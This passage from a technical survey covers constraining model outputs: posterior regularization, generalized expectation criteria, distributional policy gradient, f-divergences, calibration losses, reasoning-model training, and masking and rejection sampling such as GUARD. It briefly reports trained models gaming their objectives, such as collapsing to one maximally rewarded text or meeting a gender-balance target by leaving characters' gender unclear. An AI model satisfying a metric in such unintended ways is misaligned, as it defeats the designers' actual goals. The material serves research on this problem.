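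The Bayesian method often scored best on the sparsity measure, but its tags were often less informative than those of plain EM. A good value of φ is therefore weak evidence of a good model, even when φ encodes something true.

Constraining only an average helped in one of their applications. They trained Bulgarian and Spanish parsers by transferring grammatical links from English through word alignments, and some of the transferred links were wrong. They required the parser to keep 90% of the links in each sentence on average, without specifying which. Accuracy was 66.9% for Bulgarian and 70.6% for Spanish, compared with 63.8% and 67.6% for a parser trained on a single complete tree built from the transferred links.

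### When the projection predicts better than the model

Projecting at prediction time always improved word alignment, but applying the one-to-one constraint only at prediction worked less well than applying it only during training. Projection also helped when two classifiers, each with a different view of the same input, had to agree on a label.

For tagging and parsing, Ganchev and colleagues predicted with π because projecting was impractical. The parsing constraint relies on an English translation, which new sentences don't have. The tagging constraint covers a whole collection of text, and a test set of a different size might need a different penalty strength. These cases don't show that π was the better predictor. In general, projecting helped when the rule made sense for the new data and a computer could evaluate it.

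### Penalizing the model's own averages

In *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007) define such a criterion as any function that scores one of the model's expectations, and the score is added to the training objective. They argue that people find it easier to state expectations than to set parameters. For example, someone can say that at least 70% of documents containing the word "ice" should be about ice hockey rather than baseball, without knowing anything about the classifier's weights.

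A common form of the objective is

L(θ) − σ · ‖E_π[φ] − b‖²

where L(θ) is the log-likelihood of any labelled data and σ sets the strength of the penalty. Mann and McCallum use a KL divergence between the target proportions and the model's average proportions in place of the squared gap. The expectation is under π itself, with no auxiliary q.

To reduce the gap, training needs to know how each parameter affects the average. In the log-linear models of these papers, π(y|x) is proportional to exp(Σ θ_k f_k(x,y)), where each f_k is a feature that the model uses to predict labels. Differentiating gives

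∂E_π[φ]/∂θ_k = E_π[f_k φ] − E_π[f_k] E_π[φ]

This is the covariance between the model feature and the constraint feature. If the average of φ is too low, training raises the weights of the features that tend to be high when φ is high.

The covariance lets a rule about one word change the weights of others. Suppose the designer states that documents containing "puck" are about hockey. "Goal" often occurs in the same documents, so its weight for hockey rises too, and the classifier can then recognize hockey articles that never mention a puck. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008) measured this effect on messages from 20 newsgroups in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*. The method's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.643 when it used only the labeled words and 0.704 when it used all words.

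The covariance is slow to compute for sequences because it requires the joint probability of a label at one position and a pair of labels at another, for all combinations of positions. For a sequence of n words and K possible labels, the time grows as nK³, compared with nK² for ordinary inference. If φ depends on pairs of neighbouring labels, the time grows as nK⁴. With 11 labels, nK³ and nK⁴ are 11 and 121 times nK².

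A model can also match a target for an average and still be useless. Mann and McCallum describe a task with three classes in proportions of 50%, 35% and 15%. Training sometimes found a model that assigned exactly these probabilities to every item. The average matched the target, but the first class always had the largest probability, so the classifier put every item in it. To prevent this, they sharpened the probabilities before averaging, so that each item counted almost entirely towards its most likely class.

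### Learning from proportions and from words

Mann and McCallum tested class proportions as the only extra information. On a protein-structure task with two classes and 83,000 unlabelled examples, a classifier given the proportions and two labelled examples reached 57.1% accuracy, compared with 52.4% without the proportions. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, reached 55.4% with 100 labelled examples. The advantage of using proportions had vanished by 1,000 labelled examples, when accuracy was 65.44% with them and 65.43% without.

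These results assume that the designer knows the true proportions, which the researchers computed from all the data. They also tested wrong proportions on a task of recognizing names in news text, where the largest class made up 84% of the data. Setting that class's proportion to 61% reduced accuracy only a little, but using an almost uniform distribution over the classes reduced it seriously. In splitting citations into fields, proportions estimated from a handful of labelled examples gave little or no benefit. With true proportions and a single labelled citation, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 37.3%.

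Druck and colleagues asked whether labelling words is a better use of a person's time than labelling documents. Three people labelled 100 candidate words and then 100 documents for each of three topic pairs, such as baseball and hockey, and could skip unclear items. Labelling the words was 3.7 times faster on average. In telling messages about IBM computers from those about Macs, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, compared with 77% for ten minutes of labelling documents. The annotators labelled the documents second, so practice should have favoured the documents. But three people are a small sample, and one of them had trouble picking relevant words.

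### One problem, several approximations

Two related methods date from the same years. Constraint-driven learning, the citation method of Chang and colleagues, searches for the labelling with the highest model score after subtracting penalties for broken rules, then retrains the model on that labelling or on a few of the best. In 2009, Liang, Jordan and Klein proposed a Bayesian method that treats the bound b as a noisy measurement of φ on the unobserved true labels.

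Ganchev and colleagues showed that generalized expectation, posterior regularization and constraint-driven learning all approximate the Bayesian method. Write p_N(b | φ) for the probability of measuring b when the true value is φ. Each method then maximizes L(θ) plus a different term:

| Method | Term added to L(θ) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian measurements | log E_π[p_N(b given φ)] |
| Generalized expectation | log p_N(b given E_π[φ]) |
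| Posterior regularization | max over q of log p_N(b given E_q[φ]) − KL(q‖π) |
| Constraint-driven learning | the same, with all of q on one labelling |

The Bayesian term is intractable for almost every kind of noise, so all three methods approximate it. Generalized expectation moves the expectation inside p_N. Posterior regularization also replaces π with a nearby distribution q, and constraint-driven learning further requires q to put all its probability on a single labelling.

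This ordering shows which step introduces the weakness of constraining an average. Suppose the measurement is that a sentence has between one and three verbs, and the true count cannot fall outside that range. In the Bayesian term, a labelling without a verb contributes nothing, because the measurement would be impossible if that labelling were true. Once the expectation moves inside, only the average number of verbs matters, so verbless labellings can have positive probability as long as other labellings bring the average to at least one. Constraint-driven learning partly reverses this by putting all of q on one labelling. The average of φ is then its value for that labelling, so a large enough penalty forces the chosen labelling to contain a verb. However, the algorithm discards every other labelling, even one that scored almost as well.

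Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2009) compared these approximations in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*. Their algorithm alternates between two steps: finding a distribution q that fits the constraints and is close to the model, and refitting the model to q's averages. It optimizes the same objective as posterior regularization with penalized slack, although they derived it from maximum entropy.

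On ten document-classification tests, alternating projections did significantly better than generalized expectation in three and significantly worse in two. In another test, the model had to split apartment advertisements into fields such as rent and size, without any labelled examples. Given the same constraints on words, alternating projections reached 61.2% and generalized expectation 66.6%, so the covariance appears to help. The researchers then added a rule that 90% of neighbouring words belong to the same field, and alternating projections rose to 68.1%. Generalized expectation would have taken K⁴ time with this rule, which they considered impractical.

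They also compared their method with constraint-driven learning on citations, using the same rules:

| Labelled citations | Labels only | Alternating projections | Constraint-driven learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 79.8% | 85.1% | 79.4% |
| 300 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 88.2% |

The comparison with constraint-driven learning mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the model, though Bellare and colleagues credit the gains to their method. Chang and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, while the other two columns come from a conditional random field with much richer features. With 300 labelled citations, the conditional random field beat constraint-driven learning by almost six points even without rules. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained on labels alone, where the rules add about twelve points with 5 labelled citations and less than one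 with 300.

One rule, that each field appears at most once, depends on the whole sequence and doesn't decompose into local terms. Bellare and colleagues therefore estimated the averages under q by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one label at a time given the others. The final model was still quick to use, because the rule applied only to q.

### Into neural networks

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) extended the procedure to neural networks in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*. At each training step, they project the network's current predictions to get a "teacher" that respects the rules. The "student" network then learns from a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's predictions. The mixture favours the true labels early in training, because a teacher built from an untrained network makes poor predictions.

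One of their rules concerns film reviews and similar text. In a sentence of the form "A but B", the sentiment of the whole should match that of B. Hu and colleagues give each label a degree of truth r between 0 and 1 under the rule, and the teacher is

q(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(−λ(1 − r(x,y)))

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.4 to the whole sentence being positive, but 0.9 to clause B being positive. Under the paper's definition, the rule has a truth value of 0.95 for the label "positive" and 0.55 for "negative". With λ = 6, the teacher's probability for "positive" is 0.88, and training moves the student's probability towards that value.

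The designer chooses λ here based on how confident they are in the rule, so, as with other penalties on slack, nobody knows in advance how often the rule will fail.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classification and on finding names in text. Both teacher and student did substantially better than a network trained on labels alone. The teacher generally did better than the student, but the student remains useful where checking the rule is slow or impossible at prediction time. Projecting a finished network once, without the repeated teaching, worked much worse, which agrees with the result for word alignment. *LogicMP* (2023) keeps this design but computes the teacher with a network layer that performs approximate inference over many logic rules at once.

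The teacher is easy to compute for classification, which has few possible labels, but translation has too many possible outputs to list. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 80 candidate translations of each sentence and rescaled both distributions to sum to one over those candidates. A translation outside the sample does not affect that step, however well it fits the rules.

They measured Chinese–English translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The ordinary neural system scored 29.1. Posterior regularization with bounds scored 30.6 at best, and loose bounds often made training unstable. Their own version, which learns a weight for each feature instead of setting bounds, scored 32.5. It scored 32.0 without a final step, much like predicting with q, that uses the features again to choose among the finished model's candidate translations. The extra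 training added three days to the original four.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with SMT as Posterior Regularization*, moved further from the original method. They had no human translations to learn from, so their neural system trained on its own output and reinforced mistakes such as rendering the French "malade" (ill) as "ill-fated". In place of q, they used an older kind of statistical translation system, built on tables of frequent phrases. It learned from the neural system's translations, dropped rare errors, and produced cleaner text for the next round of neural training. The method beat the previous best results for English–French and English–German translation without parallel text. It has no feature function or bound. The only "rule" is whatever a phrase table can represent, and both steps are approximate.

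### What does not carry over to large language models

The exact calculations depended on short-range structure. Forward-backward works because a tag depends only on its neighbours, but a large language model conditions every token on all the earlier ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and there is no known shortcut for summing over them. This is a problem even when φ is a sum over positions, such as the number of times a word appears. Multiplying the model's probabilities by exp(−λφ) still doesn't produce a model from which the next token can be drawn with little computation.

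The guarantee that J never falls is also lost. It holds only if the projection finds exactly the nearest distribution and the refit improves the fit to it. With a language model, the designer estimates the projection from samples and refits by gradient steps on more samples, so either step can lower J.

The likelihood term also has a different role. In the tagger, the sentences are observed data, so the likelihood falls if the model fits them less well. When the rule concerns text the model itself writes, there is no observed data unless the designer supplies some. If the designer projected the latest model in every round, damage from one refit would carry over into the next. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this by always projecting the original base model.

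Generalized expectation criteria carry over more easily. The gradient formula holds for any differentiable model if the derivative of log π(y|x) with respect to θ_k takes the place of f_k. That derivative averages to zero under the model, so the covariance reduces to

E_π[φ · ∂log π(y|x)/∂θ_k]

and samples from the model can estimate it. The rule needn't decompose, and φ can be any scorer. The squared penalty of Smith and colleagues belongs to this family.

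Sampling avoids the computation needed for an exact calculation, but it adds noise. Rare harmful replies cause the same problem here as in the search for λ, because a batch with no harmful reply gives an estimated gradient of zero, and the model learns nothing about the rule from it.

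## Training a language model to match the projected distribution

The weight p₀(x) exp(−λφ(x)) lets a designer compare two finished replies, but generating a reply requires the probability of each next token, which the formula doesn't give. The usual solution is to train a copy of the base model, π, until its output distribution is close to the projection q.

### Why the projection cannot write

The projection does imply a probability for each next token. It equals the base model's probability for that token multiplied by

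A(text so far + token) / A(text so far)

where A is the average of exp(−λφ) over all the ways the base model might finish the text. Suppose a reply begins "You will", and the base model continues with "regret" 5% of the time and "enjoy" 95% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of replies starting "You will regret" turn out to be threats, and none of the others do. Under a total ban on threats, A is 0.4 after "regret" and 1 after "enjoy". The probability of "regret" falls to 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.97, or 2.1%.

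This calculation depends on how replies end, which is unknown at the second word. Estimating A for every token in a real vocabulary would mean sampling many thousands of complete replies to choose a single word. Khalifa and colleagues also considered Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly makes random changes to a text until the results follow q. It can be extremely slow, and it is hard to tell when it has run for long enough. Training moves the extra computation to the start, so the finished model writes as fast as the base model.

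Some projections are probably impossible to match through training. Khalifa and colleagues imagine a rule that accepts or rejects a sentence based on its hash, a scrambled number computed from the text, so that about half of all sentences pass, effectively at random. The projection is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base model, but to match it, a model would have to compute the hash of a sentence while writing it.

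### The distributional policy gradient

If the designer had samples from q, ordinary next-token training on them would minimize KL(q‖π). The parameters would move in the direction E_q[∇log π(x)], where ∇log π(x) is the change that most increases the probability of x. Importance sampling makes this possible without samples from q. The designer draws texts from another distribution s, called the proposal, and weights each one by q(x)/s(x):

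E_q[∇log π(x)] = E_s[ (q(x)/s(x)) · ∇log π(x) ]

Khalifa and colleagues turned this identity into a training algorithm, an adaptive version of the distributional policy gradient:

1. Set both π and s to the base model.
2. Draw a batch of texts from s.
3. For each text x, compute the weight p₀(x) exp(−λφ(x)) / s(x), and move the parameters of π along ∇log π(x) in proportion to it.
4. Estimate KL(q‖π) and KL(q‖s) from the same texts. If π is closer to q, replace s with a copy of π.
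5. Go back to step 2.

Step 3 leaves out the normalizing constant Z. With one target, this only rescales the steps, but with many prompts it would scale each prompt's update by that prompt's own Z. For a ban, Z is the base model's rate of compliance, so the prompts on which the base model breaks the ban most often would get the smallest updates.

In the four-reply example with a 1% limit on harm, the starting weights are moderate, at 1.1 for a harmless reply and 0.1 for a harmful one. A rule that only one text in a thousand satisfies is much harder to train for. A compliant text then has a weight of 1,000 and every other text has a weight of 0, so most batches of 100 texts contain none that comply and don't change the model. Step 4 solves this if training makes any progress. Once π complies in 10% of its texts and becomes the new proposal, the weight of a compliant text drops to about 10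 and nearly every batch contains several.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this step by training GPT-2 to use "US", "Paris" or "Vampire", which appeared in roughly one in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 texts respectively. Training with a fixed proposal was much slower, and the gap widened as the word became rarer.

### Seventeen rules and a set of biographies

Their main experiments in 2020 imposed 17 per-output rules on GPT-2, one at a time. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics, and four required a classifier to give the text a label such as "very positive" or "clickbait". They compared the algorithm with three kinds of reinforcement learning:

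- The first rewarded compliance and nothing else. It reached high compliance very early, at the cost of repetitive text.
- The second used the projection's own weight for each text as the reward. The highest reward goes to the single most probable compliant text, so the model learned to produce that text. Under the "very positive" rule, all 10,000 sampled texts began "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"
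- The third, a method by Ziegler and colleagues, rewarded compliance but subtracted a penalty for KL divergence from GPT-2. Its compliance was slightly higher on average than that of the distributional policy gradient, but its outputs were less varied and its training was less stable. Under the "very positive" rule, two texts made up about 80% of its output.

The second comparison is the most informative because both methods started from the same formula for q. One rewarded the model for producing texts that are probable under q, while the other trained it to produce each text as often as q does.

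The distributional policy gradient stayed closest to GPT-2 and gave the most varied text overall, but average compliance had not reached 100% when training stopped after 30,000 steps. The biography experiments, which mix rules about proportions with per-output rules, also fell short:

| Rules imposed together | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
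| Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| Women, and only sports | 7.4%, 17.5% | 31.9%, 92.9% | 50%, 100% |
| Women, and only art | 7.4%, 11.4% | 36.6%, 88.6% | 50%, 100% |
| Women, and only business | 7.4%, 10.1% | 37.7%, 82.4% | 50%, 100% |
| Women, and only science | 7.4%, 1.2% | 28.8%, 74.7% | 50%, 100% |

The four profession targets in the second to fifth rows applied at the same time. In the last four rows, the final share rises with the initial share. Scientists went from 1.2% to 74.7%, and sportspeople went from 17.5% to 92.9%. It was easier to make the model write less about a common subject than more about a rare one.

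### Where the shortfall comes from

Noisy weights are one possible cause, so Khalifa and colleagues ran a test without them. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", which are true samples from the projection. They set aside 500 for validation and trained GPT-2 on the rest in the ordinary way. The loss on the validation texts was lowest when 56% of the model's own texts contained the word. Further training raised compliance, but by then the model was memorizing its training texts.

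They took this as a hint that some rules are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the original model. The choice of KL(q‖π) may matter just as much. Suppose π has the right relative probabilities for all compliant texts but still breaks the rule in a share v of its outputs. Then

KL(q‖π) = −ln(1 − v)

At 56% compliance this is 0.58 nats, a small part of the loss on a whole text, which is summed over all its tokens. With only 4,100 training texts, overfitting can easily raise the loss by more than better compliance lowers it. The objective is also a weak safeguard for a ban because, by the same formula, a chatbot that still makes threats in 1% of its replies could be only 0.01 nats from a target that never makes any.

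### Other ways to measure the mismatch

Every reasonable divergence is zero when π equals q, so the choice would not matter if training could reach q. Since it doesn't, different divergences lead to different models. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derived one training rule for a large family of them. An f-divergence has the form

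D_f(π‖q) = E_q[ f(π(x)/q(x)) ]

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0, plus an extra term if π produces texts that q rules out. Its gradient is

∇D_f(π‖q) = E_π[ f′(π(x)/q(x)) · ∇log π(x) ]

This is the gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning with −f′(π(x)/q(x)) as the reward. The reward changes during training, because it depends on how often the model already produces the text. The table gives its value, apart from constants that have no effect, for three kinds of text:

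| Divergence | Text that q rules out | Text 10 times too common | Text 1,000 times too rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖π) | 0 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| KL(π‖q) | −∞ | −2.3 | 6.9 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.69 | −0.60 | 6.2 |

With KL(q‖π), one rare text can outweigh the rest of the batch, which makes training noisy. KL(π‖q) heavily penalizes texts that are unlikely under q, and Go and colleagues could not use it for a target that gives some texts zero probability. Total variation gives only two possible rewards, so its updates stay noisy even when the model nearly matches the target. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, avoids very large and infinite rewards.

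Go and colleagues compared the four on 13 tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2. On the tasks that required particular words, training on KL(q‖π) did worst, even when the results were scored by KL(q‖π). They also tried targets that the network could represent exactly, and training on KL(q‖π) still lagged far behind. Limited capacity therefore can't fully explain the shortfall, and noise probably contributes a good deal.

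Across tasks, KL(π‖q) gave high compliance and low variety, and KL(q‖π) gave the opposite. Jensen–Shannon was in between, and no other divergence beat it on both measures, so the paper recommends it as the default. The ordering held in models up to 1.5 billion parameters. Even with a better divergence, the trained models fell short of the target. In one task, a classifier rated GPT-2's writing about Muslims as less respectful than its writing about Christians, and training closed only about 38% of the gap on average.

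### Calibration with two losses

Smith and colleagues returned to the problem in October 2025 with much larger models and two training objectives. Their reward loss estimates λ from samples of the base model and then minimizes KL(π‖q). Substituting the formula for q gives

KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖p₀) + λE_π[φ] + log Z

The last term doesn't depend on π, so this is standard reward training with −λφ as the reward, except that the bound determines λ, so the designer doesn't have to choose a reward scale by hand.

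Their relax loss does without λ. It is

(E_π[φ] − b)² + w · KL(π‖p₀)

where w sets the importance of staying near the base model. This has the structure of a generalized expectation criterion. Dividing by w and changing the sign gives −KL(π‖p₀) − (1/w)(E_π[φ] − b)², which is the earlier objective with the log-likelihood replaced by closeness to the base model and σ equal to 1/w. The comparison is an inference from the two formulas. Smith and colleagues present the loss as an approximation to a constrained optimization problem.

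If π could be any distribution, minimizing the relax loss would also give a tilted base model, with λ = 2(E_π[φ] − b)/w. Since λ is proportional to the remaining violation, the model is tilted only if some violation remains. In the four-reply example with a 1% target, the model that minimizes the loss would still give harmful replies 4.9% of the time with w = 0.1, 1.9% with w = 0.01 and 1.1% with w = 0.001. In theory, a small enough w makes the excess negligible, but it leaves little to keep the model close to the base.

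Squaring the average gap in a batch overestimates the true squared gap, on average, by the variance of that batch average, even when the true gap is zero. Smith and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of this variance.

They tested both losses on several kinds of generator. In the language experiment, Gemma-2-9B wrote children's stories about eight professions. The prompt already asked for men and women with equal probability, but a large imbalance remained. Training with the relax loss removed up to 94% of this imbalance. The 2020 method removed about 81%, and the reward loss slightly more than that. The relax loss also moved the model further from the base. Their feature scored female characters as 1, male characters as −1 and characters of unclear gender as 0, with a target average of 0. A model could therefore meet the target by leaving every character's gender unclear.

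Two protein generators produced too few of the flat structures called beta strands. Training with the relax loss reduced the distance between their mix of structures and that of natural proteins by a factor of almost 5 for the first generator and 2 for the second. The reward loss reduced it by factors of 2 and 1.6. Sampling from the first generator with more randomness also increased variety, but 74% of its designs then failed a plausibility test, compared with 14% after calibration.

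The image experiment shows how a model can come close to its required averages in an unwanted way. A generator of wild animal faces drew lions in 36% of its images and foxes or wolves in under 7%. Smith and colleagues wanted six animals in equal shares, so they constrained five of them to 16.7% each, leaving 16.7% for everything else. They intended the remainder for cheetahs, but any other image, such as a house cat, also counts toward it. The relax loss cut the distance from equal shares by two thirds, from 0.306 to 0.101, but raised the share of images showing none of the six animals from about 0.3% to 8%. An exact projection would have kept cheetahs and other images in their original ratio, so the 8% results from training error, not from the rule.

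Training is less effective when the outputs it targets are rare. In a simulation, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the probability of an unlikely outcome, using 100 samples per step for 5,000 steps. Training removed 80–90% of the error when the outcome's initial probability was one in 100 and about half when it was one in 1,000, and results were worse still for rarer outcomes. A limit on severe harm would usually target rare outputs too, and a language model is much harder to train than the small model in the simulation.

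### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are a good test because a computer can check whether their answers are correct. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning with correctness as the reward. This improves a model's first attempt but often makes its attempts more alike, so extra attempts help less.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) instead used the base model conditioned on correctness as the target. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. For each problem, they estimated Z, the base model's chance of writing a correct proof, from only four attempts. Using 128 attempts gave no clear improvement.

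They used a family of divergences with a dial α. The reward for a proof y is

(q(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

with a cap at 10 to prevent instability. At α = 0, training minimizes KL(q‖π). As α approaches 1, the reward depends only on whether the proof is correct, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested the models on 200 unseen problems, measuring how often a single attempt succeeded and how many problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts:

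| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |

GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. A model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty solved fewer problems than the base model when each was given 256 attempts per problem. Models trained with low values of α kept more of the base model's range, although the model with α = 0.25 solved only four more problems than the base model.

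Every output of the target distribution is correct, but the trained models got only 62–72% of single attempts right. Part of the gap comes from testing on new problems. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to the checker does little harm in theorem proving but could be more worrying when a model is being trained to follow a policy.

They attribute the loss of variety to KL(π‖q), the divergence implicit in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, used that same divergence and still got more variety. Their target tilts the base model by exp(−λφ), with φ as minus the reward and λ = 15, which they chose because it worked best. There is no bound. Alongside the model, they trained a small network to estimate log Z for each question x, and they minimized the square of

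log Z(x) + log π(y) − log p₀(y) + λφ(y)

which is zero for every answer y when π matches the target. For long answers, they divided both log probabilities by the number of tokens to keep training stable. This changes the target, because the tilt then grows with the length of the answer.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO did better on two of the six. When a language model scored the variety of solutions, the method's score was almost twice PPO's.

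So the direction of the divergence is unlikely to be the only cause of lost variety. The results in the proof table also support this, since GRPO with a strong KL penalty came close to α = 0.25 on both measures. Much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the base model in the objective at all.

### Choosing a method

The most useful thing to measure first is the base model's acceptance rate, the share of its outputs that satisfy the rule. If a tenth of its outputs satisfy a per-output rule, the designer can train on those alone. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this also minimizes KL(q‖π), although a fixed set of texts makes overfitting more likely. If only one output in a thousand satisfies the rule, using an adaptive proposal takes far less compute. If even fewer do, the first proposal can be the base model with an instruction to follow the rule.

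Violations can be too rare to appear in most training batches. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, only about one in twenty batches of 512 replies contains a harmful one. The designer could mix in samples from a proposal distribution that produces harmful replies more often, and adjust the sample weights to correct for this.

The sampling budget affects the choice between the two calibration losses. One run on Gemma used 200 batches of 512 stories and took six hours on a single H100 GPU. Finding a good w for the relax loss takes several such runs. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest trying the reward loss first and the relax loss if the result isn't good enough. With dozens of constraints, estimating λ can fail, which may rule out the reward loss.

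How much variety to give up depends on the use. A low α suits a theorem prover, which can make hundreds of attempts and discard the failures. Jensen–Shannon or a high α is better for a chatbot with a safety rule, because the chatbot usually answers once and breaking the rule is worse than repetitive wording. Some violations will remain either way, but software can check each output and reject those that break the rule. Training greatly reduces the number of rejected outputs. The original GPT-2 would have to write about 217 texts on average to get one containing "amazing", and a model that complies 56% of the time would need fewer than two.

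## Enforcing a rule on every output at generation time

Training can make a forbidden text very rare but not impossible. A language model scores every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero, so no text has a probability of zero. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that this limits every method that relies on fine-tuning alone, including reinforcement learning. If training cuts threats to one reply in 100,000, a chatbot that sends a million replies a day still sends about ten threats a day.

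Bans are also hard to learn from filtered examples. A dataset without the word "bad" contains no examples of the mistake, so Kim and colleagues expect fine-tuning to need a huge dataset to make the word much rarer.

### A limit on token-by-token models

Software can get around the softmax by setting a token's probability to exactly zero, but there is another obstacle. For a per-output rule, the distribution q is the base model conditioned on compliance. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that, if P differs from NP, there is a base model and a rule, both quick to compute, for which no quick token-by-token model has the distribution q. "Quick" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. The widely accepted conjecture that P differs from NP implies that for some problems a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but cannot quickly tell whether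 one exists.

The proof uses one such problem, called 3SAT. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

1. Let the base model write a formula followed by an assignment, with a nonzero probability for every possible pair.
2. Let the rule accept a text only if the assignment makes the formula true, which a program can check quickly.
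3. Under q, a formula then has a nonzero probability of appearing as the first part of a text only if some assignment makes it true.
4. Suppose a quick token-by-token model had the distribution q. Anyone could feed it a formula, multiply the probabilities it gives to the formula's tokens, and see whether the result is zero. This would solve 3SAT quickly, which contradicts the conjecture.

Enforcing the rule is difficult because the model must write the formula before the assignment. To avoid dead ends, it would have to determine in advance whether the text can still be completed without breaking the rule.

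The theorem concerns exact matches for the hardest rules and doesn't rule out close approximations. Some rules are easy, such as requiring every text to start with a given phrase, because the model can continue from that phrase. But for an ordinary neural language model, Kim and colleagues know of no exact token-by-token solution even for a ban on a single word.

### Why masking distorts the output

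The most common way to enforce a rule during generation is token masking, which blocks invalid tokens at each step. Masking performs a KL projection of the next-token distribution at each step, but the combined result is not a KL projection of the distribution over whole texts.

Suppose a model begins its replies with one of two openings, each half the time. The first leads to a banned word in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. Compliant replies with the first opening make up 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of all replies, and compliant replies with the second make up 45%. Conditioning on compliance rescales these shares to 10% and 90%. Masking has no effect until the banned word is about to appear, after the model has generated the opening, so each opening still begins half of the replies.

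| | Base model | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opening | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Second opening | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| KL divergence from base model (nats) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

The divergences are calculated assuming that the banned word can come up at only one point in a reply. Conditioning and masking both enforce the ban, but masking changes the model more than necessary. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the banned word is "malaria". Conditioning makes the model less likely to begin a sentence about what mosquitoes raise the risk of, whereas masking lets the model begin that sentence and then forces it to name some other risk.

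Masking can force a model into a very poor continuation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A masked model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no sensible way to continue because "mortgage" is too long.

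Masking may also leave an output unfinished. In JSON, a common data format, a model can keep opening brackets, each one valid, until it reaches its token limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that masked outputs satisfied a JSON rule only about 95% of the time within a limit of 128 tokens.

### Rejection sampling

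The simplest way to sample from q exactly is to draw complete texts from the base model until one complies. If a fraction Z of the base model's texts comply, this takes 1/Z draws on average, which equals exp(KL(q‖p₀)). That number can be impractically large. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 500 test files for a database program, and only 2 fitted the required grammar.

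Rejection can also impose an average constraint by keeping each text with probability exp(−λφ). For the chatbot with a 1% limit on harm, the software would keep every harmless reply and one in eleven of the harmful ones. But releasing a reply that the scorer has just marked as harmful, only to meet a target exactly, would be strange, so a total ban is usually the more natural rule once software checks every reply.

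### GUARD: train first, then reject

Kim and colleagues combine training with rejection in GUARD. They train a model π to approximate q, mostly with the distributional policy gradient, then draw texts from π until one satisfies the rule. Every output satisfies the rule, although harmful texts that the scorer misses still get through.

The accepted texts don't follow q exactly, because π is only an approximation. Let a be the acceptance rate of π, and let r be the distribution of accepted texts. For a compliant text y, r(y) = π(y)/a, so

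q(y)/π(y) = (q(y)/r(y)) · (1/a)

Taking logarithms and averaging over texts drawn from q gives

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖r) − ln a

KL(q‖π) is the sum of KL(q‖r) and −ln a. The first term measures how far the distribution of accepted texts, r, is from the ideal, q. The second measures how much sampling is needed, since each accepted text takes 1/a draws on average. Neither term can be negative, so reducing KL(q‖π) lowers the upper limit on both. The distributional policy gradient minimizes KL(q‖π).

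The identity also makes KL(q‖π) a more sensible objective for a ban. Training on this objective is a weak safeguard on its own, but with a filter that rejects violations, sampling from a model that breaks the rule in 1% of its outputs takes only about 1% more draws.

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two rules that the base model rarely satisfied. In one test, Gemma-2B had to include "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens. In the other, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories received a sad opening and had to finish with a sentence that a classifier scored above 0.98 for positive emotion. The researchers compared GUARD's trained model with the base model given an instruction or example in its prompt, and applied the same filter to both.

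| | Required word | Positive ending |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, base model | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
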